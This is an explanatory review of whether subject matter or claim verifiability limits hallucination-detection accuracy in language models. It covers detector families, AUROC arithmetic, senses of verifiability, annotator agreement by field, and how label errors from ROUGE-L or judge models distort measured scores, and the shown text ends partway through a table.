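# Whether subject matter or claim verifiability limits the accuracy of hallucination detection

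## What hallucination detectors do and why their accuracy differs by subject

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Even the strongest models hallucinate. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in law, health, business and other fields. It answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its other responses are wrong, partial or declined answers.

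A hallucination detector is any method that scores how likely a model's output is to be a hallucination, so that a person or another program can check the doubtful outputs. Detectors work much better on some subjects than on others. One explanation is that nobody can check the claims in the subjects where detectors do poorly, in which case a better detector would not help. But low accuracy can also come from problems with the detector, the model or the test, which researchers can at least partly fix.

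### Basic terms

A statement can be unsupported without being false. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, treats it as a relation between a statement and a body of evidence, which may support the statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined. If a summary includes a claim that appears nowhere in the original document, the claim is a hallucination relative to that document, even if it is true. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent meaning for the word "hallucination".

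A claim is a single statement extracted from a model's output that could be judged true or false. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, one each about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. Some detectors score each claim and others score the whole response.

To train or test a detector, researchers need each output labeled as hallucinated or sound, and they often automate the labeling. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses the model GPT-4o-mini to assign the labels.

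The base rate is the share of outputs in a test set that are hallucinated, and it can vary widely for a single model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Darshan and colleagues measured 29% on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and 71% on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents. Published "hallucination rates" sometimes measure something different. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. By that definition, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 15 would have a hallucination rate of 25%, while its base rate would be 5%.

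### Four families of detector

The most direct way to test a claim is to look it up. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis reviewed 50 studies and found that evidence-based methods mostly split the output into claims, then compare each claim with material from Wikipedia, a structured database or a web search. A second model usually makes the comparison by judging whether the passage implies the claim. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that these methods can be no better than the documents they retrieve.

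Consistency-based detectors need no documents. They ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning sign. In an example from Darshan and colleagues, a model asked "Who composed 'The Mission'?" gave the answers "various", James Horner and The Doors. The correct answer is Ennio Morricone, and a detector can flag the error because the answers disagree. In another example, the model answered three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball. He plays football, but a detector that looks only for disagreement misses the error.

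The most common technique in the review by Bestetti and colleagues, used in 17 of the 50 studies, is to have a language model judge whether an answer contains hallucinations. The judge can be a separate model or the one that wrote the answer. It can also make mistakes, and if it shares a gap in knowledge with the model under test, it may approve the errors that gap causes. In six of the 17 studies, the judge also receives retrieved evidence, so the technique overlaps with evidence-based methods.

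The last family reads the model's internals. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every word position; that list is a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, using outputs with known labels, to predict whether an output is hallucinated. Once trained it is cheap, because it needs only a single answer. It does require access to the model's internals, which companies that offer their models only as an online service do not give. (Some detectors use just the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words. They need less access than a probe and more than a judge.)

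Much of this work follows three methods from 2023. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al.) compared sampled answers with one another. Semantic entropy (Kuhn et al.) grouped the samples by meaning before measuring disagreement, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" would count as the same answer. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell) was an early hidden-state probe. Later methods mix these ideas. SEP, which Li and colleagues include, trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids repeated sampling. The more recent *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) adds trainable inputs to the model so that a probe can classify its hidden states more easily.

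### How AUROC measures a detector

Most studies report a detector's accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) interprets this as the probability that a hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a sound one.

Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three sound answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each sound one makes nine pairs. The answer at 0.9 beats all three sound answers, and so does the one at 0.7. The one at 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.6. Eight pairs out of nine are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In general:

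AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (hallucinated outputs × sound outputs)

A detector that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cutoff above which an answer is suspect. The base rate doesn't directly affect it either. If every sound answer in the example appeared twice, 16 of 18 pairs would be ranked correctly, and the AUROC would stay the same.

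However, the AUROC depends heavily on which outputs are in the test. Removing the two borderline answers, at 0.4 and 0.6, leaves four pairs, all in order. The AUROC is then 1.0, even though the detector has not changed.

Detection accuracy also depends on whether a model repeats the same error. Darshan and colleagues split the errors of four models into those that mostly repeated and those that varied from one sample to the next. Disagreement among answers separated the varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but for the repeated errors the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, around chance or worse. They warn that part of this gap is built in, because they used agreement among the answers both to sort the errors and to compute the score. With other measures of how much the responses varied, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model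 and dataset.

### One detector, two subjects

A detector that scores 0.90 on one subject and 0.60 on another would put nine pairs in ten in the right order on the first subject, but only six in ten on the second, which is close to the five in ten expected from guessing.

Real gaps can be wider than this. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained one kind of probe on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, separately for each of three question sets. The probe reads the activity of individual neurons, which is closely related to hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on open-ended questions from the web. A medical version of the same model gave the same ranking, with scores of 0.955, 0.735 and 0.612. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that answers to open-ended web questions vary more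 and so give the probe less to learn from.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, and their results suggest caution about concluding that web questions are simply a hard subject. The table gives the AUROC for one detector from each of three families. ScientistQA asks which of two scientists fits a description, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

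| Detector | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (looks up evidence) | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares repeated answers) | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 |
| SAPLMA (reads hidden states) | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 |

How hard a subject is for hallucination detection depends on the detector and the evidence it has. ScientistQA is the easiest set for MiniCheck and the hardest for SelfCheckGPT, while the mathematics problems are hardest for MiniCheck and easiest for SelfCheckGPT. MiniCheck had a large advantage on ScientistQA, where it could consult full profiles of the scientists. SelfCheckGPT did little better than chance on the same claims, though they were easy to check with the right documents.

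### What could cause the gap

The six main possible explanations for why accuracy differs by subject are claims that nobody can check, bad labels, an unfair comparison, information that the model lacks, a poor readout, and a detector trained on another subject.

Whether a claim can be checked depends on the evidence, the checker, and the time and money required. A subject may have many claims that the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes. In those cases, there is no right answer for either the detector or the person labeling the claim to find.

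Hallucination labels can be wrong even when the correct answer is clear. Cavus and colleagues labeled a question hallucinated if none of ten sampled answers contained the reference answer. If a model answers correctly all ten times but uses a wording missing from the reference list, the question is still labeled hallucinated. A detector may correctly rank that answer as sound, but the wrong label lowers its measured accuracy. If one subject allows more wordings than another, measured accuracy will fall more in that subject.

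Datasets used to compare subjects often differ in other ways too. Li and colleagues found that, with Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA scored 0.93 on the use of software tools and 0.67 on summaries. These are types of task, so a researcher who tested medicine with multiple-choice questions and history with essays could easily mistake an effect of task for an effect of subject. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested small models in three domains and found that base rates differed 37-fold between them. High scores can also be misleading, so *PARALLAX* (2026) compares each AUROC above 0.85 with that of a text-only baseline and treats a difference under 0.05 as a warning that the detector may be relying on surface wording.

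Sometimes the model never learned the relevant fact, or learned a wrong one. Tong and colleagues sorted errors on TriviaQA by apparent cause and attributed 37% to missing knowledge and 48% to wrong knowledge. Their detector removes an influential keyword from the question and measures how the model's preference between two answers shifts. It scored 0.910 on the ScientistQA questions for which they had confirmed that the model knew the relevant facts, and 0.794 on the full set.

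A detector may also fail because it does not extract information that the model holds. The readout is the step that turns information inside a model into a verdict, through a probe, the model's own yes-or-no answer or a stated confidence. In tests by Li and colleagues on Llama 3.2 3B, one hidden-state method, MIND, averaged 0.75 across all the tasks and another, CCS, averaged 0.57. Both had access to the internals of the same model as it gave the same answers, so those internals contained at least some of the information that CCS missed.

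Finally, a probe may have been trained on a different subject from the one it is used on. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that simple probes do very well within a dataset, but that the pattern they rely on varies between datasets, which can make it hard to apply a probe trained on one dataset directly to another.

I expect these causes often occur together in obscure subjects, where a shortage of written material could leave the model without the facts, the evidence-based detector without documents, and the annotators without a reliable answer.

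The experiment by Cavus and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a difference in accuracy using only the published scores. They trained the probe separately on each question set, so a mismatch between training and test subjects cannot explain the fall from 0.974 to 0.628. Every question also had a reference answer, so the claims could be checked. The fall could still come from mislabeled answers, a different mix of errors, gaps in what a small model has learned, a probe that works poorly on some kinds of question, or any combination of these.

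## What it means for a claim to be verifiable

People use "verifiable" for at least five properties of a claim. A reference answer, like those Cavus and colleagues had for their questions, guarantees only some of them. Some unverifiable claims are impossible for any checker to verify, but others can be checked with a better document or more time.

### Five senses of "verifiable"

The most basic requirement for a verifiable claim is that it is either true or false. "The US Supreme Court ruled in Miranda v. Arizona in 1966" is true. "Robert Frost's poem 'The Road Not Taken' is a warning against regret" is an interpretation, and a reader may reasonably hold that no fact makes one interpretation of a poem correct.

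A claim can also be true or false when no evidence about it exists. Suppose a model generates the claim that two strangers on a train in 1911 talked about the weather. If neither stranger left a record, nobody will ever find out whether they did. A detector might score the claim correctly by chance, but nobody could confirm that it had.

Often the evidence for a claim exists but is missing from the document or database the checker has to use. For example, the maximum dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult in Britain is 4 grams in 24 hours, and this figure is in the packet leaflet. A checker who has only a hospital letter about a broken wrist cannot confirm it.

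The checker must also be able to find and use the evidence with reasonable time and effort. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts needed an average of 6 minutes per fact. At that rate, one expert would need about 13 hours to check the 129 facts in the study's reference set for factual precision. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that healthcare professionals may not have time to compare model output with its cited sources, and tests whether models can save them the effort by attaching exact quotations to clinical claims. The best systems, such as GPT-5.4, fully backed about 75% of their claims this way. Claude Haiku 4.5 backed 24.9%, largely because it failed to copy the quotations accurately. Many of the other claims may still be checkable, but the reader would have to search for the evidence.

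Finally, competent people may examine the same evidence and reach different verdicts. The table applies all five tests to five kinds of claim.

| Claim | True or false? | Does evidence exist? | Is it in the supplied source? | Is checking affordable? | Would experts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court ruled in a named case in 1966 | Yes | Yes, in court records | Only if the source covers case law | Yes | Yes |
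| The maximum daily dose of a common drug is 4 grams | Yes | Yes | Yes in the leaflet, no in the letter about a wrist | Yes | Yes, if the claim specifies the patient and country |
| A poem is a warning against regret | Disputed | The poem and its critics, who may not settle it | Same problem | Reading is cheap, but may not settle it | Often not |
| A named party will win the next election | Yes, at the latest after the vote | Not yet | Not yet | Yes, for anyone who can wait | Yes, after the vote |
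| Two strangers discussed the weather in 1911 | Yes | No | No | No | They have nothing to judge |

No checker can ever verify a claim that has no truth value or no evidence at all for or against it, but these are the only claims permanently out of reach. They cannot have well-founded labels, so they don't belong in a true-or-false test for detectors. They also can't explain a detector's low score on a benchmark whose labels all rest on solid evidence. They do cause problems when a benchmark offers only two labels, because annotators then have to label them anyway.

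### Supported, contradicted or undetermined

In Belikova and Rykov's three-way scheme, evidence E supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. For an input x, E can be a source that comes with the input, C(x); material that a system retrieves for it, R(x); or a reference for the state of the world's knowledge at time t, W_t.

The same claim can therefore receive different verdicts depending on what it is checked against. The paracetamol claim is undetermined relative to the hospital letter but supported relative to the leaflet. An election forecast is undetermined relative to today's W_t, but a later W_t, after the vote, will support or contradict it. Checking a claim against C(x) tests faithfulness to the source, while checking it against W_t tests factual accuracy. A summary that repeats an error in its source is supported by C(x) and contradicted by W_t.

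When annotators have only two labels, they have to give undetermined claims one or the other, and benchmarks differ on which. FActScore (2023), which scores long answers claim by claim, uses the labels "supported" and "not supported", so undetermined claims get the same label as contradicted ones. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of answers about political news, uses the opposite rule. Its fact-checkers mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it. Everything else counts as true, including ambiguous claims and those in legitimate dispute.

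The choice can change the result enormously. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, about a million of them with GPT-5-mini. A judge model extracted up to ten claims from an article and compared each with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. For GPT-5-mini, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undetermined. FActScore's labels would put about 32% of these claims on the hallucinated side, while the NewsBench rule would put 1.2% there. A third option is to leave the undetermined claims out:

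precision = supported claims ÷ (supported claims + refuted claims)

The figures above give a precision of about 98%. A reader could therefore conclude from the same articles and evidence that GPT-5-mini is right 68%, 98% or 99% of the time.

The line between "refuted" and "undetermined" is uncertain. A human annotator reviewed 99 claims that the judge model had split evenly among supported, refuted and undetermined, and classified 37 as supported, 24 as refuted and 38 as undetermined. The judge model had labeled too many claims refuted, so even the 1.2% may be too high.

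Some benchmarks keep more of the distinctions. Belikova and Rykov describe ANAH, which has separate labels for contradictory statements, statements that are unverifiable because they lack evidence, and sentences that contain no fact to check. FactCheckBench first labels whether a claim is worth checking, then whether the retrieved evidence completely supports it, partially supports it, refutes it or is irrelevant.

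### Competing definitions of hallucination

Researchers also disagree about whether an undetermined claim is a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, and 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

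Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" only for wrong answers that a model gives without expressing doubt. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, similarly classifies a fabricated claim as a hallucination when the model presents it as fact, and a wrong answer with a clear sign of hesitation as an ordinary error.

An older scheme divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict a source, and extrinsic ones, which add information that can't be verified from the source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps these names but redefines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. By this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training is inaccurate but not hallucinating. A controversial statement isn't a hallucination either, as long as the training data contain evidence for it.

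Checking a claim against the model's training data avoids disputes about what is true, but the checker must find the relevant passage, which could be anywhere in that data. Bang and colleagues avoid this search by generating questions from Wikipedia pages, which they assume most advanced models were trained on.

Suppose a model generates the claim that a nineteenth-century chemist repeated an experiment forty times, but no record of the number survives. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, would count this as a hallucination, because their category of "unverifiability" covers claims that no trustworthy source supports. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, would not, because his formula requires a claim to be both unsupported and incorrect. Bang and colleagues would need to know what was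 in the model's training data. Even before a detector is run, a subject with many such claims would have a high base rate of hallucination under one definition and a low one under another.

### Difficulty, obscurity and subjectivity

A question can be hard to answer even when its answer is easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds.

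Obscure claims can be easy to check. Bang and colleagues sorted Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central each page is in the network of links, as a rough guide to how often its subject appears in training data. Even for the most obscure group, the answer to each question is on a known page. A claim about a famous subject, meanwhile, may be impossible to check. Historians have written at length about what Werner Heisenberg told Niels Bohr when they met in Copenhagen in 1941, but nobody recorded the conversation and the two men later gave conflicting accounts.

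Subjectivity can depend on how a claim is worded. The claim that "The Road Not Taken" is ironic is an interpretation, but it becomes a claim about the record if it is worded as something a particular critic said. An objective claim may still be unverifiable, like the one about the strangers on the train.

### How common unverifiable claims are

Jamshidi studied six language-model agents that answered questions and read one another's replies. He split their answers into 85,022 claims and found 2,189 (2.6%) unverifiable "because of insufficient external evidence". The share was 2.2% for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 3.2% for TriviaQA.

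One would expect such low figures from questions with known answers. The claims also come from only 1,317 questions, with 24 outputs for each, so many probably repeat one another. Jamshidi labeled 5,540 claims as hallucinated, or 6.5% of the total. Counting the unverifiable claims as hallucinated too would have raised the share to 9.1%.

The 30.5% that Saeed and Razniewski report is much higher, partly because they asked for whole articles and so let the model choose which facts to mention. It is also higher because they looked up evidence by the subject's name alone, so a claim counted as undetermined if the subject's own Wikipedia article didn't settle it, even if another article did. When they ran the same model with the same settings on a sample of 500 articles, only 6.0% of the claims were undetermined. The share evidently depends heavily on which articles are sampled.

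Abu Ahmad and colleagues took 958 claims that two models, GPT-4o-mini and Sonar, had made about scientific topics. Two annotators judged whether each was "check-worthy", meaning a scientific claim definite enough to verify. Both accepted 654 claims, or 68%. They rejected some of the others as opinions and many as too vague, such as a claim that one kind of image-recognition model is "more accurate", with no comparison given.

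The three studies therefore measured different things: whether a verifier found enough outside evidence, whether one encyclopedia article settled the claim, and whether the claim was definite enough to check. None of them estimated how many claims have no evidence anywhere, so they don't show how often a lack of evidence permanently limits detection.

### How far annotators agree in different fields

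Abu Ahmad and colleagues also asked whether the evidence supported the claims that both annotators considered check-worthy. Each field had its own pair of annotators, who each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. They worked from a reference document that combined a survey paper or encyclopedia article with snippets from a web search.

The table gives their raw agreement and Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

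κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Field | Claims both found check-worthy | Raw agreement on support | κ on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 154 of 199 (77%) | 85% | 0.57 |
| Engineering | 102 of 200 (51%) | 72% | 0.39 |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 152 of 191 (80%) | 61% | 0.28 |
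| Social and behavioural sciences | 116 of 187 (62%) | 69% | 0.19 |
| Arts and humanities | 130 of 181 (72%) | 73% | 0.06 |

Annotators gave the same verdict more often in arts and humanities (73% of the time) than in the physical sciences (61%). Yet arts and humanities had by far the lowest κ, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues take as a sign of greater subjectivity.

The two measures diverge because κ depends on how common each label is. If both annotators call most claims supported, they will often agree by chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 71% in arts and humanities and 46% in the physical sciences. The annotators agreed on all 14 claims about the philosopher Frantz Fanon and still got a κ of zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, likewise warns that κ is unstable when most items get the same rating.

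The low κ still matters for hallucination detection because it means the two annotators, though they agreed on most claims, hardly agreed on which ones belonged to the rarer label. If that label is "unsupported", which claims count as hallucinations depends largely on who labeled them, and this would limit a detector's measured accuracy.

Poor evidence could also have caused some of the disagreement. Facebook was the most common source of evidence for arts and humanities claims across all the model outputs in the study. The annotators might have agreed more with better sources, which would mean the problem was the evidence supplied rather than the subject.

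### Why the name of a domain says little about its claims

Every domain mixes claims people can check with claims they can't. In law, the date of a ruling is on record, but a claim about how a court will decide a pending case is a forecast, and whether a judgment was well reasoned is partly a matter of opinion. A medical record can confirm the dose a patient received but not what the patient said in an unrecorded consultation. Readers can look up the year a poem was published but may disagree about its meaning.

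The same mixture appears in the claims that Abu Ahmad and colleagues collected. Both annotators in arts and humanities gave a check-worthy rating to the claim that deconstruction, a school of philosophy, criticizes "logocentrism". Both annotators in the life sciences rejected a claim that hospital staff are motivated to provide excellent care, because it was too vague. Engineering had a much smaller share of check-worthy claims than arts and humanities, even though it sounds like the more factual field.

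Agreement also varied more within fields than between them. Average agreement on whether the evidence supported a claim ranged from 61% to 85% across fields. Within the physical sciences, the annotators agreed on 93% of the claims about one type of image-recognition network but on only 15% of those about video diffusion models, which generate video. In arts and humanities, agreement ranged from 33% for claims about a theory of functional explanation to 100% for claims about Fanon. Each of these topic figures is based on 20 claims or fewer, and the researchers deliberately chose the topics with the highest and lowest automatic scores, so the spread is probably wider than in a random sample. Even so, the spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that each field has a single level of verifiability.

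The field names are also misleading. The researchers narrowed "physical sciences and mathematics" to computer science to match topics to their annotators' expertise, and all ten topics were about artificial intelligence. "Arts and humanities" consisted of articles from an encyclopedia of philosophy, so the table can't be used to compare physics with literature. The ten "life sciences" topics included the plastic polypropylene and a solid electrolyte, apparently because an automatic classifier had put the papers in the wrong field.

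Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing which questions to ask. Alansari and Luqman (2026) built the Arabic benchmark *HalluScore* from an initial pool of 1,500 questions. They removed 347 that were duplicates or ambiguous, asked for opinions, had conflicting answers in reliable sources, or lacked a trustworthy reference. Later stages removed more questions and added 500 new ones, leaving 827. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators labelled 17 models' answers to HalluScore questions, and κ was between 0.94 and 0.977 for every model. The benchmark's two largest domains are entertainment and language, which few people would pick as the easiest subjects to verify.

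Alansari and Luqman excluded law from their benchmark. They reasoned that legal rules vary from country to country, especially in the Arab world, so many questions would have no single correct answer and annotators would label them less consistently. This was a design judgment, and they report no annotator agreement figures for legal questions.

Other evidence suggests that legal experts can agree when they work from the same text. In *From Judgments to Issues*, two annotators used several five-point scales to rate a model's summaries of the issues in 20 court judgments. Depending on the scale, they gave identical scores in 64% to 100% of cases, and their scores were within one point of each other in at least 89%. They were rating quality rather than judging whether claims were true, but both could refer to the court judgments.

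Naming the country and the date often resolves the difficulty that led Alansari and Luqman to exclude law. Their own benchmark does this in a question about Qatar's value-added tax rate in 2025. The answer depends on Qatari law, but they classify the question under economics.

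## How unreliable labels cap the measured accuracy

Claims that nobody can check often get the wrong label, which can lower a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose half the outputs in a test set are hallucinated and the annotators can check only 70% of the outputs. If they guess on the other 30%, about half of those guesses will be wrong, so about 15% of all labels will be wrong. A detector that ranked every output perfectly would then score about 0.85 instead of 1.0.

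### The rule for random errors

Let *a* be the share of outputs labeled hallucinated that are actually sound, and *b* the share of outputs labeled sound that are actually hallucinated. AUROC compares outputs labeled hallucinated with outputs labeled sound, one pair at a time. Either label in a pair can be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair. The table shows how common each kind is, with an example for a = 0.2 and b = 0.1.

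| Output labeled hallucinated is really | Output labeled sound is really | Share of pairs | Example | Chance that the order looks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | Sound | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.72 | True AUROC |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | (1 − a)b | 0.08 | ½ |
| Sound | Sound | a(1 − b) | 0.18 | ½ |
| Sound | Hallucinated | ab | 0.02 | 1 − true AUROC |

When both outputs are really hallucinated or both are really sound, their order is a coin toss. When both labels are wrong, a correct ranking looks like a mistake. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives:

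observed AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2

In the example, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.71.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this rule for classifiers in general. The rule holds when label errors do not depend on the detector's score within each true class. For example, among the truly hallucinated outputs, the mislabeled ones must have the same distribution of scores as the correctly labeled ones. Every detector's measured accuracy then moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the detectors' ranking stays the same, apart from sampling error, as long as a + b is less than 1.

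Both a and b depend on the base rate of hallucination as well as on how often annotators make mistakes. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of hallucinated outputs and 10% of sound ones. If half the outputs are hallucinated, a and b are both 0.1, and a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.90. If only a tenth are hallucinated, half the outputs labeled as hallucinated are sound. Then a is 0.5, b is about 0.01, and a perfect detector's measured AUROC falls to 0.74. The base rate can therefore have a large effect on AUROC when labels are unreliable, although it has no direct effect when they are correct.

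Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of the ceiling on measured accuracy. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate on a balanced test set, the 85% agreement that Abu Ahmad and colleagues found in the life sciences implies a ceiling of about 0.92 for labels from one annotator. The 61% they found in the physical sciences implies about 0.73.

Still, random errors would have to be very common to explain the widest gaps between subjects. Cavus and colleagues measured 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on open-ended web questions. If their probe were equally good on both and the biomedical labels had no errors, a and b would have to add up to 0.73 on the web questions, where a sum of 1 would mean the labels carried no information.

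### Errors that favor or penalize a detector

Automated labels often violate the assumption behind the rule. Many studies label an answer by its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the reference is "George Eliot". The answer "The novel Middlemarch was written by George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans" is correct, but its ROUGE-L score is only about 0.24 because most of its words are not in the reference. A study using the common cutoff of 0.3 would label it "hallucinated".

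Labeling this correct answer a hallucination raises the measured AUROC of a detector that tends to give long answers high hallucination scores, and lowers the AUROC of one that gives them low scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed mathematically that label errors correlated with a detector's scores can push its AUROC in either direction. They also tested eight detection methods on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of labeling the answers. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with real detectors when the labels were based on word overlap or similarity, but came last when they came from a language-model judge.

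*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L labels with labels from the judge GPT-4o-mini on the same answers. The table gives AUROC for three detectors. Perplexity measures how little probability the model assigned to its own words, and length-normalized entropy measures uncertainty across several sampled answers, adjusted for their length. NQ-Open consists of real Google queries. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, but the models answered without the passages.

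| Detector and model | Labels | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Mistral 7B | ROUGE-L | 0.852 | 0.516 | 0.843 |
| Perplexity, Mistral 7B | Judge | 0.584 | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | ROUGE-L | 0.778 | 0.707 | 0.769 |
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | Judge | 0.742 | 0.705 | 0.832 |
| Length-normalized entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | ROUGE-L | 0.521 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
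| Length-normalized entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | Judge | 0.605 | 0.611 | 0.636 |

The labels also change which datasets look hard. With ROUGE-L labels, perplexity scores 0.34 higher on NQ-Open than on SQuAD, but with judge labels the gap is only 0.08. Semantic entropy does about equally well on NQ-Open and TriviaQA with ROUGE-L labels, but with judge labels it scores 0.09 higher on TriviaQA. A researcher who used only one set of labels could wrongly attribute these differences to the questions.

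In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. After four repetitions, measured AUROC on NQ-Open had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

### Correct answers labeled as hallucinations

A judge model can also introduce systematic errors, especially if its instructions define hallucination differently from the benchmark. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested this on 900 answers from three small models, which each answered the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. A human annotator, who could look up outside sources, labeled an answer hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific claim. A second annotator labeled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (κ = 0.81).

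Seven language models then judged the same answers with two prompts. The first told them to treat anything the reference did not support as a hallucination. The second told them to look for contradictions and false claims, as the human annotators had. The table shows results for four judges on the 300 answers from Mistral 7B. "Wrongly flagged" means the judge called an answer hallucinated and the human did not, and "missed" means the reverse.

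| Judge | Unsupported claims count: κ | Wrongly flagged / missed | Only false claims count: κ | Wrongly flagged / missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 144 / 0 | 0.62 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 117 / 2 | 0.63 | 32 / 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 28 / 18 | 0.71 | 24 / 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 65 / 43 | 0.22 | 2 / 117 |

GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers under the first prompt. A short reference rarely supports everything in a full sentence, so GPT-5.4 probably followed the instructions more literally than Claude Opus 4.7 did. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra detail from answers, the share of sound answers wrongly flagged under this prompt fell from 53% to 23%. Llama 3 8B missed most of the hallucinations under the second prompt.

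The study did not test any detectors, but its counts allow a rough estimate of how high their measured accuracy could go. With GPT-5-mini's labels, a perfect detector would score about 0.75 under the first prompt and 0.81 under the second. These figures assume that labeling errors are random, but the errors fall mostly on answers with extra detail, so the measured score could be higher or lower. Subjects that invite longer explanations could also have more wrong labels, even if their claims are just as easy to check.

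### Random and realistic errors in TRIVIA+

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of label error directly. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers from three models to questions about supplied documents, some more than 90,000 characters long. Up to six people labeled each sentence.

The researchers then made four sets of worse labels. A language-model judge produced one set, which was 74.9% accurate. For each of the other three, the researchers changed 15% of the labels. They used the verdicts of annotators who had disagreed with the majority in one set, substituted individual dissenting verdicts at random in another, and flipped labels at random in the third, the only method that ignores the content of the answer.

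The table gives the F1 scores of three detectors against each set of test labels. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. F1 depends on the cutoff and the base rate, so the AUROC rule does not apply to it.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Judge shown three examples | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 0.675 | 0.692 | 0.663 |
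| Language-model judge | 0.763 | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Individual dissenting verdicts | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.612 |
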